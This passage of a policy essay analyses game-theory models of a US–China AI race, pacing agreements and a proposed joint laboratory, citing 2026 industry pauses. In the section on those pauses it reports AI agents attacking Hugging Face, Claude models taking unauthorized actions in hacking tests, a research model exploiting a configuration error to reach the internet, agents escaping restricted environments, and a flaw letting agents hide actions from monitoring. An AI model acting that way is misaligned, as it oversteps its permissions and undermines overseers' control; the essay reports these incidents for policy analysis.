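The value of c is an average over all possible outcomes, so a c of 20 could mean a 10% chance of losing 200. Someone who thinks AGI will bring permanent dominance (a large A − B) and the dangers are exaggerated (a small c) will see a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects a contest with no final winner will see a stag hunt even if they aren't very worried about safety. Root's sabotage model also allows for cooperation once it includes dangers that threaten everyone.

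### How sure a country has to be

Abraham and colleagues' payoffs for a stag hunt determine how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does so too, though the researchers don't calculate this threshold.

Racing improves a country's position by 16 whatever the other side does. If the rival holds back, racing raises the expected prize from 60 to 76, and if the rival races, from 44 to 60. Holding back avoids the cost c only if the rival also holds back, because one racing country is enough to create the danger. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is better when q × c is greater than g, or

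q > g/c

If g is 16 and c is 20, a country needs to be more than 80% sure that its rival won't race. If c is 40, it needs to be more than 40% sure. The required confidence never falls to zero, however bad the danger, because a country that is certain its rival will race can't avoid the danger and may as well improve its odds of winning.

That last result depends on an assumption that is easy to reject. In the RAND model, a cautious country that wins the race still suffers the full harm if its reckless rival sped up. Suppose instead that the danger arises only when a reckless country wins. Then a country that holds back alone has a 30% chance of winning and preventing the disaster, and in this example it should hold back whenever c is above about 53. But the same change makes it safer to race alone, since the cautious rival may win. The game would remain a prisoner's dilemma until c reached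 about 23, instead of 16. So the race becomes harder to stop when the danger is moderate, but when the danger is extreme, a country would hold back even without assurance that its rival will.

### What sharing the model would change

Suppose the two countries agree that whoever gets AGI first will share it, and this raises B from 20 to 90. The gain from racing alone falls from 16 to 0.2 × 10 = 2. With c at 20, each country needs to be only 10% sure that the other will hold back for restraint to be rational. Even with c at 10, which made the original game a prisoner's dilemma, 20% would be enough.

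Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to race gains 2 points by racing too. This holds as long as A is greater than B. Sharing makes it much easier to trust a rival enough to hold back, but two governments that expect the worst of each other will still race.

This calculation also assumes that the loser gets the model even if the winner broke the agreement. A government that has left a joint laboratory to race alone seems unlikely to hand over what it builds. If sharing happens only when both countries hold back, it no longer lowers the gain from racing alone. It can still help by raising the reward for cooperating:

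| What happens to the prize (c = 20) | R | T | P | S | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loser gets 20 | 60 | 56 | 40 | 24 | 80% |
| The loser always gets 90 | 95 | 77 | 75 | 73 | 10% |
| The loser gets 90 if both held back, otherwise 20 | 95 | 56 | 40 | 24 | 29% |
| Each gets 60 if both held back, otherwise the loser gets 20 | 60 | 56 | 40 | 24 | 80% |

In the third row, sharing creates a lot of new value. The two countries get 190 between them instead of 120, because a second country can use the model at little cost to the first. This fits medicines and economic growth. In the last row, sharing only divides the original 120 equally, which fits military power better, since one side's advantage is the other's disadvantage. The required confidence is then back at 80%. (A cautious government might still prefer a certain 60 to an even chance of 100 or 20, so the last row slightly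 understates the case for sharing.)

Goldstein and Salib expect AI's civilian uses to matter most, so they should like the third row. Aschenbrenner, who thinks AGI matters mainly for military dominance, could accept the arithmetic and still say that sharing does very little unless it also binds a country that cheats.

### A race with many rounds

Countries can change their pace, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until AGI arrives. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. If it doesn't arrive, both countries collect ordinary returns from AI and choose again.

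In the first version, each country picks one pace and sticks to it. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, so countries get an average of nine rounds of ordinary returns before it arrives. With g at 16 and c at 10, a country that races alone expects to be 6 points better off when AGI arrives. It will still hold back if going slowly earns at least 6/9, or about 0.67, more per round than racing alone. Going slowly might earn that much if safer products win customers' trust.

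But racing might also bring in more money before AGI arrives, because better models sell. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. That is right if holding back earns more in the meantime. If a country that races alone earns 1 more point a round, nine rounds of racing gain it more than the 4 points it saves by holding back when c is 20, so a distant AGI makes cooperation harder.

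In the second version, countries can respond to each other. Both hold back until one speeds up, and then both race permanently, a strategy called a *grim trigger*. If we leave out the ordinary returns and set c to 10 again, a cheater now gets a head start for only one round, in which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 16 = 1.6. Cheating also commits both countries to a race that leaves each of them 10 worse off. Two selfish countries can therefore keep holding back, even though the same payoffs would create a prisoner's dilemma in a single round. The threat works because neither side knows which round will be the last. If both knew, they would race in that round, so they would have nothing to lose by racing in the one before it, and the same reasoning would lead them to race from the first round.

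Two features of the model make this look easier than it would be. Racing doesn't raise the chance that AGI arrives. Leads also don't accumulate, so a country that cheated for five rounds before anyone noticed would be no further ahead when its rival began to respond. Even so, Abraham and colleagues conclude that each government needs ways to verify what the other is doing.

### How likely a disaster has to be

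People usually argue about the chance of an AI disaster, which the cost c hides. It's simple to separate the chance from the size. Suppose that winning the race safely is worth W, a disaster costs D, and a pause by both countries counts as zero. If the chance of disaster is p, a country that builds superintelligence while its rival pauses can expect

(1 − p)W − pD

When this is below zero, a country whose rival pauses would rather pause too. That happens when

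p > W/(W + D)

If losing control of AI is as bad as winning the race is good, a mutual pause is stable only if the chance of losing control exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of AI taking over at 10% or more. By their estimates, a mutual pause would be stable if losing control is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, which doesn't seem an extreme view of an event that could kill everyone.

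The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, because a country can't lose to a rival that is pausing. So warnings about a Chinese victory can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. They do raise the confidence a country needs that its rival will pause, as they did with Katzke and Futerman's numbers.

The threshold is probably too low for two reasons. First, p is the chance of disaster for a country that builds alone. With no rival close behind, that country can take more care, so its p should be lower than the figure people have in mind for a close race. Second, counting a pause as zero ignores whatever people lose while they wait, such as cures that AI might have found. If winning is worth 10, a disaster is worth -90 and waiting is worth -5, the threshold rises from 10% to 15%.

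If a disaster is very unlikely, the countries may not even want a deal. With the same W and D, a 1% chance of disaster, and a penalty of 4 points for losing, each country expects about 2 points from a mutual race and 0 from a mutual pause, which is a deadlock.

### When one country is ahead

The calculations so far treat the two countries as equals, but the United States has more compute and better models. Roussel and colleagues instead model a frontrunner and a laggard. A country that races goes faster but accepts a 15% chance that its superintelligence will cause a catastrophe, while one that pauses accepts no risk. They measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

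This produces four possible "worlds". In *safe harmony* both countries pause, and in *preemption* both race. In *trust* each pauses if it expects the other to. In *subversion*, a more surprising case, the frontrunner pauses because it would probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance of getting ahead.

The paper gives formulas for the boundaries between these worlds. The table below applies them to a winner-take-all race in which speed matters a great deal. "Well ahead" means the frontrunner would win nine times out of ten if both sides moved at the same pace.

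| Cost of a catastrophe | Evenly matched | One country well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.0 to 1.6 | Both race | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 1.6 to 3.7 | Depends on trust | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 3.7 to 8.9 | Depends on trust | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

When the race is uneven, the country that is behind is the main obstacle to a pause. Evenly matched countries can agree to pause if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but a country that is far behind will join only if the catastrophe is at least 3.7 times as bad. Export controls intended to make a slowdown possible could therefore work against it, because a larger US lead might make Beijing less willing to pause even as it makes Washington more willing.

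Goldstein and Salib's footrace seems to imply the opposite, since the runner with a big lead has the least reason to stop. But nobody gets the prize in the footrace if both runners agree to stop, whereas when both countries "pause" in Roussel and colleagues' model, one of them, usually the frontrunner, still reaches superintelligence, only safely. Such a pause is closer to pacing than to a permanent ban, so the leader should like the deal and the laggard will want something in return for agreeing to it.

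The leader could offer to share the gains. If the loser gets 30% of the value of winning instead of nothing, the country that is far behind will join once a catastrophe is 2.3 times as bad as winning is good, down from 3.7. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence also helps, because a country is less tempted to sprint when it can't tell whether sprinting would win. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty halves the first threshold for evenly matched countries, from 1.6 to 0.8.

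The 15% figure is the weakest part of the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance that AI turns out very badly, but not how much a pause would reduce that chance. If the risk from racing is 5% instead of 15%, the first threshold for evenly matched countries rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

They also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence, mainly from 2023 and 2024, includes an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. They cite Biden's order on AI too, which Trump has since revoked. The incidents and calls for pacing in the summer and autumn of 2026, after the paper came out, are better evidence for their view. The paper hasn't been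 peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe.

### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei's September 2026 call for pacing prompted the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, to ask when selfish companies would slow down without a government making them. They model two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

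Each firm can change its speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. As long as the best AI is no more capable than safety research can handle, there is no danger. Once the best AI exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. *Pacing* means developing AI exactly as fast as safety research advances.

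For example, suppose that a firm's profits grow by 20% a year if it develops at top speed and that a rival at top speed takes 10 points off that growth. Safety research moves at half of top speed. To keep things simple, let the risk of disaster be the same however far AI has got ahead of safety. (The paper also covers risks that grow.) There are then three possibilities:

- If the risk is below 5% a year, the firms race. Racing together adds 5 points a year to each firm's growth compared with pacing together, which more than makes up for the danger.
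- If the risk is between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are stable. The firms prefer pacing, but neither will keep it up against a rival that always races.
- If the risk is above 10%, pacing is stable and permanent racing isn't. Even against a rival that never slows down, a firm in the lead gains by pacing for a while, because its own models are the ones creating the danger.

These three cases correspond roughly to deadlock, the stag hunt and harmony. The prisoner's dilemma is missing because the firms can see each other's progress and respond immediately, so a cheater never gets a head start.

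AI companies use their best models internally before anyone outside knows about them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. Pacing still fails in the lowest range of risk and survives any delay in the highest. In the middle range, it survives only if the delay is short enough.

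Their formula can be applied to the same invented firms, with future profits discounted at 30% a year:

| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest hidden period at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |

The lengths of time depend heavily on the invented numbers, but the pattern is useful because it shows that monitoring doesn't have to be instant, and that players who see more danger can tolerate slower monitoring. If monitoring is slower than that, both sides would still prefer pacing, but neither can rely on the other to do it, so the prisoner's dilemma comes back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies, such as the testing group METR, could shorten the hidden period. A joint laboratory would do the same for anything built inside it.

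Faster safety research helps too, because pacing then means giving up less speed. If a firm that paces could move at 80% of top speed instead of half, the two boundaries would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. At a risk of 4.5% a year, permanent racing would then no longer be stable, and the firms could settle on pacing. This works even if neither side trusts the other, so paying for safety research makes sense even for a government that expects negotiations to fail.

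In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind goes at top speed until it catches up, while the leader slows down or stops to wait, unless safety research is so far behind that waiting isn't worthwhile. A leader might find this hard to accept. Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, which fits the equilibrium until the lead runs out. After that, the leader has to rely on the other firm's interest in avoiding a disaster.

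These firms count only their own lost profits from a disaster. A government that also cares about its citizens' lives has more reason to pace, and Fudenberg and Koh make the same point about firms that care about the wider damage. But governments also have more reason to race, because they fear that a rival will rule them, while a rival in the model can at most take business away.

### What people do in simulation games

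In role-playing games about the race to develop AI, players often reach international agreements, but the agreements turn out to be fragile. Players also learn how much depends on cybersecurity, and an unexpected crisis can completely change the course of a game.

This is roughly what one would expect from people in a stag hunt, who see the benefit of a deal and then worry about whether it will hold. But it is weak evidence about real governments. Players don't answer to voters, shareholders or an army, and people who volunteer for a game about the dangers of AI may take those dangers more seriously than a president would. The organisers also decide how dangerous AI is in the game, and in the formal models that assumption largely determines whether cooperation makes sense. The crises in the games are more informative, because the models leave them out. Most of the models above fix the harm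 from a disaster at the start, whereas in a game, and presumably in life, one frightening event can quickly change everyone's estimate of it.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a different kind of exercise, run by RAND. Participants face an acute crisis for American national or economic security that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads them through its implications. This is a sensible way to find out what officials haven't prepared for. But the exercises are designed to help the United States plan, so we can't learn much from them about whether the Chinese government would keep a promise.

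### Whose estimates count

Most of these models assume that both governments hold the same beliefs about the danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation of their own model. In the first example, where g is 16, Beijing might think that c is 20 and be willing to hold back if it trusted Washington, while Washington thinks that c is 10. Washington will then race whatever it expects Beijing to do, and if Beijing knows this, it will race too. So a country's fear of AI doesn't do much to prevent a race unless its rival shares that fear and each knows that the other does.

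The models also have only two players. The United States has several leading AI companies, and one of them might be enough to create the danger. If five companies could do so, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all five keep to it is 59%. That is too low for the first stag hunt, in which a country needs to be 80% sure, but it would be enough if sharing lowered the requirement to 29%.

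The first-mover advantage is just as hard to estimate as the danger. Abraham and colleagues mention that coming second might be better than coming first, because the second country can copy the first one's work and avoid its mistakes. In their formula, B would then be greater than A and g would be negative, so each country would hold back even if the other raced. Arbel and Tokson's account of how quickly knowledge spreads suggests an advantage to coming second, while Aschenbrenner's account of a military breakthrough suggests an advantage to coming first, and we can't determine from game theory which is right about AI.

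## Whether a joint laboratory would be safer and faster

Goldstein and Salib expect that if the United States and China race, both will spend too little on keeping control of their AI, because each will worry that caution could make it fall behind. They think a joint laboratory could be more careful, since neither partner would have to fear the other. They also expect it to outpace every other laboratory. They give safety only a few sentences, but an older model provides much of the missing argument.

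### How competition cuts into safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and μ (mu), then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

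A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger μ is, the less a team can make up for low skill by dropping precautions. When μ is 1, a team with no skill that drops every precaution can tie with the most skilled team possible, if that team drops none. When μ is 6, dropping every precaution makes up for only a sixth of the range in skill.

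Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its care s by a small amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in that case it has only added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

(s × e)/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

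With two teams, and both μ and e at 1, care is 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. (If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.)

Teams that know more take more risks. A team that knows only its own skill takes less care if it is weak. If every team knows every other team's skill, the leader has to lower its care just enough that the runner-up won't try to overtake it. That level of care equals the leader's lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its care at 0.4. To win, the runner-up would have to lower its own care to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of a payoff of 1. Losing gives it a 40% chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is worth the same on average, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

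These are the chances of disaster when μ is 1, worked out from the paper's formulas:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everybody knows everybody's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

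This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms find it easier to slow down when they can see each other's progress. The results differ because those firms can respond to what they see, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their level of care only once. A team therefore can't become more careful in response to a rival's restraint, and can use what it learns about the rival only to work out how much care it has to give up to win.

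### What merging two teams would change

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects. But OpenSeek, the merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek, would leave several American companies in the race. If it turned five teams into four, the chance of disaster in the first column would fall only from 80% to 75%.

Halving the enmity among those four teams would lower the chance much more, to 50%. A joint laboratory might halve the enmity between the two governments, since both would get the models regardless of which country's researchers built them. It would do little to reduce Anthropic's or Google's enmity, since they would lose as many customers to OpenSeek as to OpenAI.

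The merger could also make the leader more careful by giving it a long lead. If everyone knows everyone's skill and enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead sets its care at 0.2, and one that is 0.5 ahead sets it at 0.5. But DeepSeek is months behind the best American companies, so adding it to OpenAI probably wouldn't put the new laboratory far ahead of Anthropic.

If every team joined the merger, the danger in the model would disappear. This follows from the model's assumptions that a team can always achieve complete safety by going slowly enough, and that a team without rivals has no reason to accept less. In reality, researchers may not know how to control a superintelligence however much time they have. A laboratory without rivals might also hurry if its governments were impatient for new medicines or economic growth.

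Even in the model, having fewer teams can increase the risk of disaster. If skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

### When competitors would be careful anyway

A joint laboratory makes AI safer only if competitors would otherwise be too careless. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, study when this happens. In their basic model, two developers race through a fixed number of steps. A careful developer completes one step per round, while a careless one completes s steps but has a probability p of losing everything it has won. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they finish together.

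When the race is short, the prize matters much more than whatever the developers earn along the way, and the result depends on two thresholds:

- Both developers do better if both are careful than if both are careless when p is above 1 − 1/s.
- Developers who copy whatever strategy pays best tend to become careful when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 comes from the advantage a careless developer has over a careful one. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against a careless one, while a careful developer wins half and nothing, respectively. Added across the two cases, the careless developer wins three times as much, before counting the danger and the time saved.

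If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but competition makes both careless. A joint laboratory would help in this range because it could choose what was best for both partners. Above 78%, competitors would be careful even without a joint laboratory. Below 33%, both gain by taking the risk, so a cautious laboratory would make them worse off.

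That last result shouldn't reassure anyone worried about superintelligence. In the basic model, a careless developer can lose only what it has won, but an AI that escaped control could kill people who had no part in the race. If the developers took that harm into account, carelessness would stop being worthwhile at a much lower level of risk.

Han and colleagues also model developers who start out careful and then copy their rival's last move. Adding them hardly changes the outcome of a short race, but careful strategies do well in a long one because developers earn more from ordinary business than they can expect from the prize. For example, a prize of 10,000 is worth 100 a round if the race takes 100 rounds but only 0.01 a round if it takes a million, compared with ordinary earnings of 4 a round. So promises to match each other's caution are more likely to last if companies think AGI is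 far away.

### One model, one flaw

The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would train a single base model for both countries, so both versions could inherit the same hidden flaw. Suppose any new base model has a 5% chance of a flaw that could lead to a loss of control. If two laboratories each build one and their mistakes are independent, there is a 0.25% chance that both models have such a flaw, but an almost 10% chance that at least one does.

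Building only one model is safer if a single bad model is enough to cause a disaster, but having two is safer if a good model can catch or contain a bad one. The second possibility may become more important, since OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a joint laboratory relied on copies of its own model as guards, they might share its blind spots. Competing laboratories' models don't make independent mistakes either, because the laboratories use similar methods and train on the answers of one another's models.

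The laboratory would also need outsiders to check its work. In 2026, OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A joint laboratory could invite the same groups in, and its American and Chinese staff could watch each other. But both governments would have staked a lot of money and prestige on the laboratory's success, so they might not want to hear about its problems.

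One dominant laboratory would also give a few people a lot of power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and that many companies should succeed instead of one winning outright. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. The joint laboratory is meant to stop the United States and China from dominating each other, but even if it succeeded, it could make each government much more powerful than its own citizens. If an American president misused the model at home, the Chinese government would have the same model but little reason to use it to defend American democracy.

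### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down several times without a joint laboratory:

| Company | When it announced the pause | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | August | High-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
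| Anthropic | November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

(Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks.)

OpenAI paused for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold afterwards. Help Net Security reports that the new security standards caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research" and that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Sam Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally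 in the meantime".

Anthropic's summer pause came after Claude models took unauthorized actions during hacking tests. The Russian article *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026) says the company also temporarily stopped its external hacking tests and had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by 31 August.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company stopped training for 11 days and set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The pause was short but useful, because the agents found previously unknown ways out of their restricted environments, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

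Only Anthropic's latest delay did not follow an incident. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build its successors. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work.

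So competitors can slow down on their own, and Goldstein and Salib's argument needs to allow for that. Some caution is in a company's own interest, since a laboratory whose model is stolen also loses its lead. Investors may tolerate caution too. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though other news may have contributed.

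But the pauses lasted weeks, and the companies considered them a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that, before its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month (possibly the same one) and warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

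A six-week pause is less significant given how fast AI is improving. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double the pace, a company that stops completely for six weeks still makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. A pause of about this length gives a company time to repair its security, but probably not to solve problems that take researchers years.

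The companies say they can't go much further alone. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amodei asked for a waiver from American competition law so that companies could coordinate, and that Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators. Altman's promise looks like the strategy of matching a rival's caution in Han and colleagues' model, so competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones.

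A joint laboratory would ease one limit on these pauses. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He would have less reason to fear that if China's best researchers worked in the same laboratory as America's, though OpenAI would still be uncertain about Anthropic.

### Talent and duplicated work

American and Chinese researchers in a joint laboratory could learn from each other only what they don't already share. Published papers, open-weight models and distillation already carry a lot of knowledge between the two countries. Many Chinese-born researchers also work for American laboratories, so a joint laboratory that hired them would mostly move talent from one laboratory to another.

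A joint laboratory would gain more from what companies keep secret, such as failed experiments and the details of how they train their best models, than from what they publish. An American team might learn how DeepSeek gets so much out of few chips, and DeepSeek's researchers could try their ideas on far more chips than they have now.

The laboratory could also stop two companies from running the same experiments. Suppose each has ten units of compute and spends six of them on work the other is also doing. Together they do 14 units of different work. If they merged, they could do 20, or 43% more.

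But the smaller partner's resources limit the saving. If America has 16 units and China has one, they can duplicate at most one unit of work. Even if all of China's work were duplicated, a merger would raise the total amount of distinct work only from 16 units to 17, or about 6%. So on this measure alone, merging OpenAI with Anthropic would probably save much more than merging OpenAI with DeepSeek.

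Some duplication is also useful. Google published the transformer, but OpenAI made better use of it at first. If one laboratory had employed everybody, its managers might have chosen a different approach. A joint laboratory could fund several teams with different ideas, as Google and OpenAI presumably do already. But it would still have a single budget, and researchers whose project was rejected couldn't easily take it to a competitor.

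### Whether governments would bring more money

Private companies can raise large sums. Anthropic's stock market listing brought in $81 billion, according to WPXI. The joint laboratory would need more than $50 billion a year from each government to outspend a rival that invests well over $100 billion a year.

Governments have so far funded AI safety work on a very different scale. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main US federal agency for testing AI at $15 million and that of its British counterpart at nearly $90 million. These figures show that Washington, at least, hasn't yet treated supervising AI as something that needs much money. But they cover only testing and exclude military projects, research grants and all of Beijing's spending, so they aren't a guide to what a government could pay for a laboratory it considered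 vital.

Public money speeds up AI only if it adds to private money. If investors stop financing Anthropic because they expect a laboratory with two governments behind it to win, the total could even fall. (Someone who wants AI to slow down might welcome that.)

The two countries could gain more by combining what each has and the other lacks. In *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the analyst Chen Jing says that the United States leads in advanced chips, foundation models and capital, while China has a large market, a strong industrial system and many applications. China is also adding electricity faster. A laboratory that could run American chips on Chinese power might grow faster than either country's companies could alone. This seems to be the best argument that cooperation would be faster, but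 such a laboratory would require Washington to send its best chips to China.

### What competition and past projects suggest

Chen also says that competition can speed up innovation, and AI prices support this. In September DeepSeek cut its prices when it released a new model. Around the same time, its V4 Pro cost $3.96 for a million output tokens (the pieces of words a model writes), compared with $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. American companies have responded with cheaper models. A joint laboratory with both governments as guaranteed customers would have less reason to cut its costs, and DeepSeek's researchers might use computing power less efficiently once they had plenty of chips.

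Governments can be slow to build large science projects together. The United States and China are both members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The members signed the founding agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor about ten years later. They are still building it, at a far higher cost than they expected, and don't plan to begin research until the 2030s. Members mostly contribute parts instead of money so that each country's industry gets some of the work. Engineers therefore have to fit together components from several continents.

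The International Space Station, which China has no part in, also took much longer than its founders hoped. Ronald Reagan called in 1984 for a station within a decade, but the first long-term crew didn't arrive until late 2000. CERN, the European physics laboratory, did better with its Large Hadron Collider. CERN's members approved the collider in 1994, and the laboratory first switched it on in 2008 and used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

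These projects may make a joint AI laboratory look slower than it would be. Most of their delays came from building machines nobody had built before, whereas OpenSeek would begin with working data centres and two experienced teams. Researchers can also train a new model in months, and software is much easier to send across borders than reactor parts. But ITER's system for sharing the work should worry Goldstein and Salib, because two governments that each paid half would probably both want half of the jobs, contracts and chips.

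CERN is the most encouraging example because it gave its members one site, a common budget and the best machine of its kind in the world. It also had little competition after the US Congress cancelled a larger American collider in 1993, so it could take 14 years to build its own without anyone overtaking it. OpenSeek would have rivals releasing new models every few months.

### Staying ahead while slowing down

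The joint laboratory is supposed to be more careful than its competitors and also stay ahead of them. It can do both for a while if it starts with a lead. Suppose its lead equals six months of work at its own careful pace, and an outside company that takes fewer precautions moves 1.5 times as fast. The company would catch up in a year, or in four months if the laboratory stopped all work to investigate a problem.

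After that, the laboratory must either speed up and take the same risks as its rivals, or give up first place, which puts one country ahead again and gives the other a reason to race.

A large advantage in compute would help. If progress depended only on compute, a laboratory with twice as much as its strongest rival could give half to safety work and still keep up. That half would easily cover the kind of monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August. But some precautions take time no matter how many chips a laboratory has. The two governments would also have to keep paying for twice as much compute as any company could afford. The laboratory could also absorb more of its rivals, but this would further reduce the competition that keeps costs down and gives customers a choice.

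Otherwise the two governments would have to limit what other companies can build. In his November essay, Amodei proposes that the law block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless their safety and security improve too. He also wants speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance. OpenAI likewise proposes that companies prove they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and making the first threshold depend on how well people can monitor the model.

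If every laboratory in both countries had to obey such limits, the joint laboratory could move slowly enough to comply without losing its lead to a company that ignored them, though secret projects would still be a danger. But the limits would make AI safer even without a joint laboratory, because they would stop every company from racing past a threshold. The laboratory would mainly make governments more willing to accept the limits. A government might agree to hold back its own companies if it knew it would get the best model anyway, but would be much less likely to agree if it expected a rival to get a better one.

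The limits would have to come early, when OpenSeek's lead would be smallest. The two companies would still be learning to work together, and any rival that moved faster would already be catching up.

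## Whether either country could cheat

OpenSeek would lose its purpose if one partner had a better model elsewhere. A private company might build one openly, or a government could build one in secret. The government would have a big advantage over any ordinary competitor because it would start with a copy of OpenSeek's model.

### A secret project that starts from the shared model

Beijing could set up a second laboratory on a military site and give it the shared model. The secret laboratory wouldn't have to repeat the training, and Beijing's staff at OpenSeek would keep passing on whatever OpenSeek discovered. The secret laboratory would send nothing back, so anything it added would put Beijing ahead.

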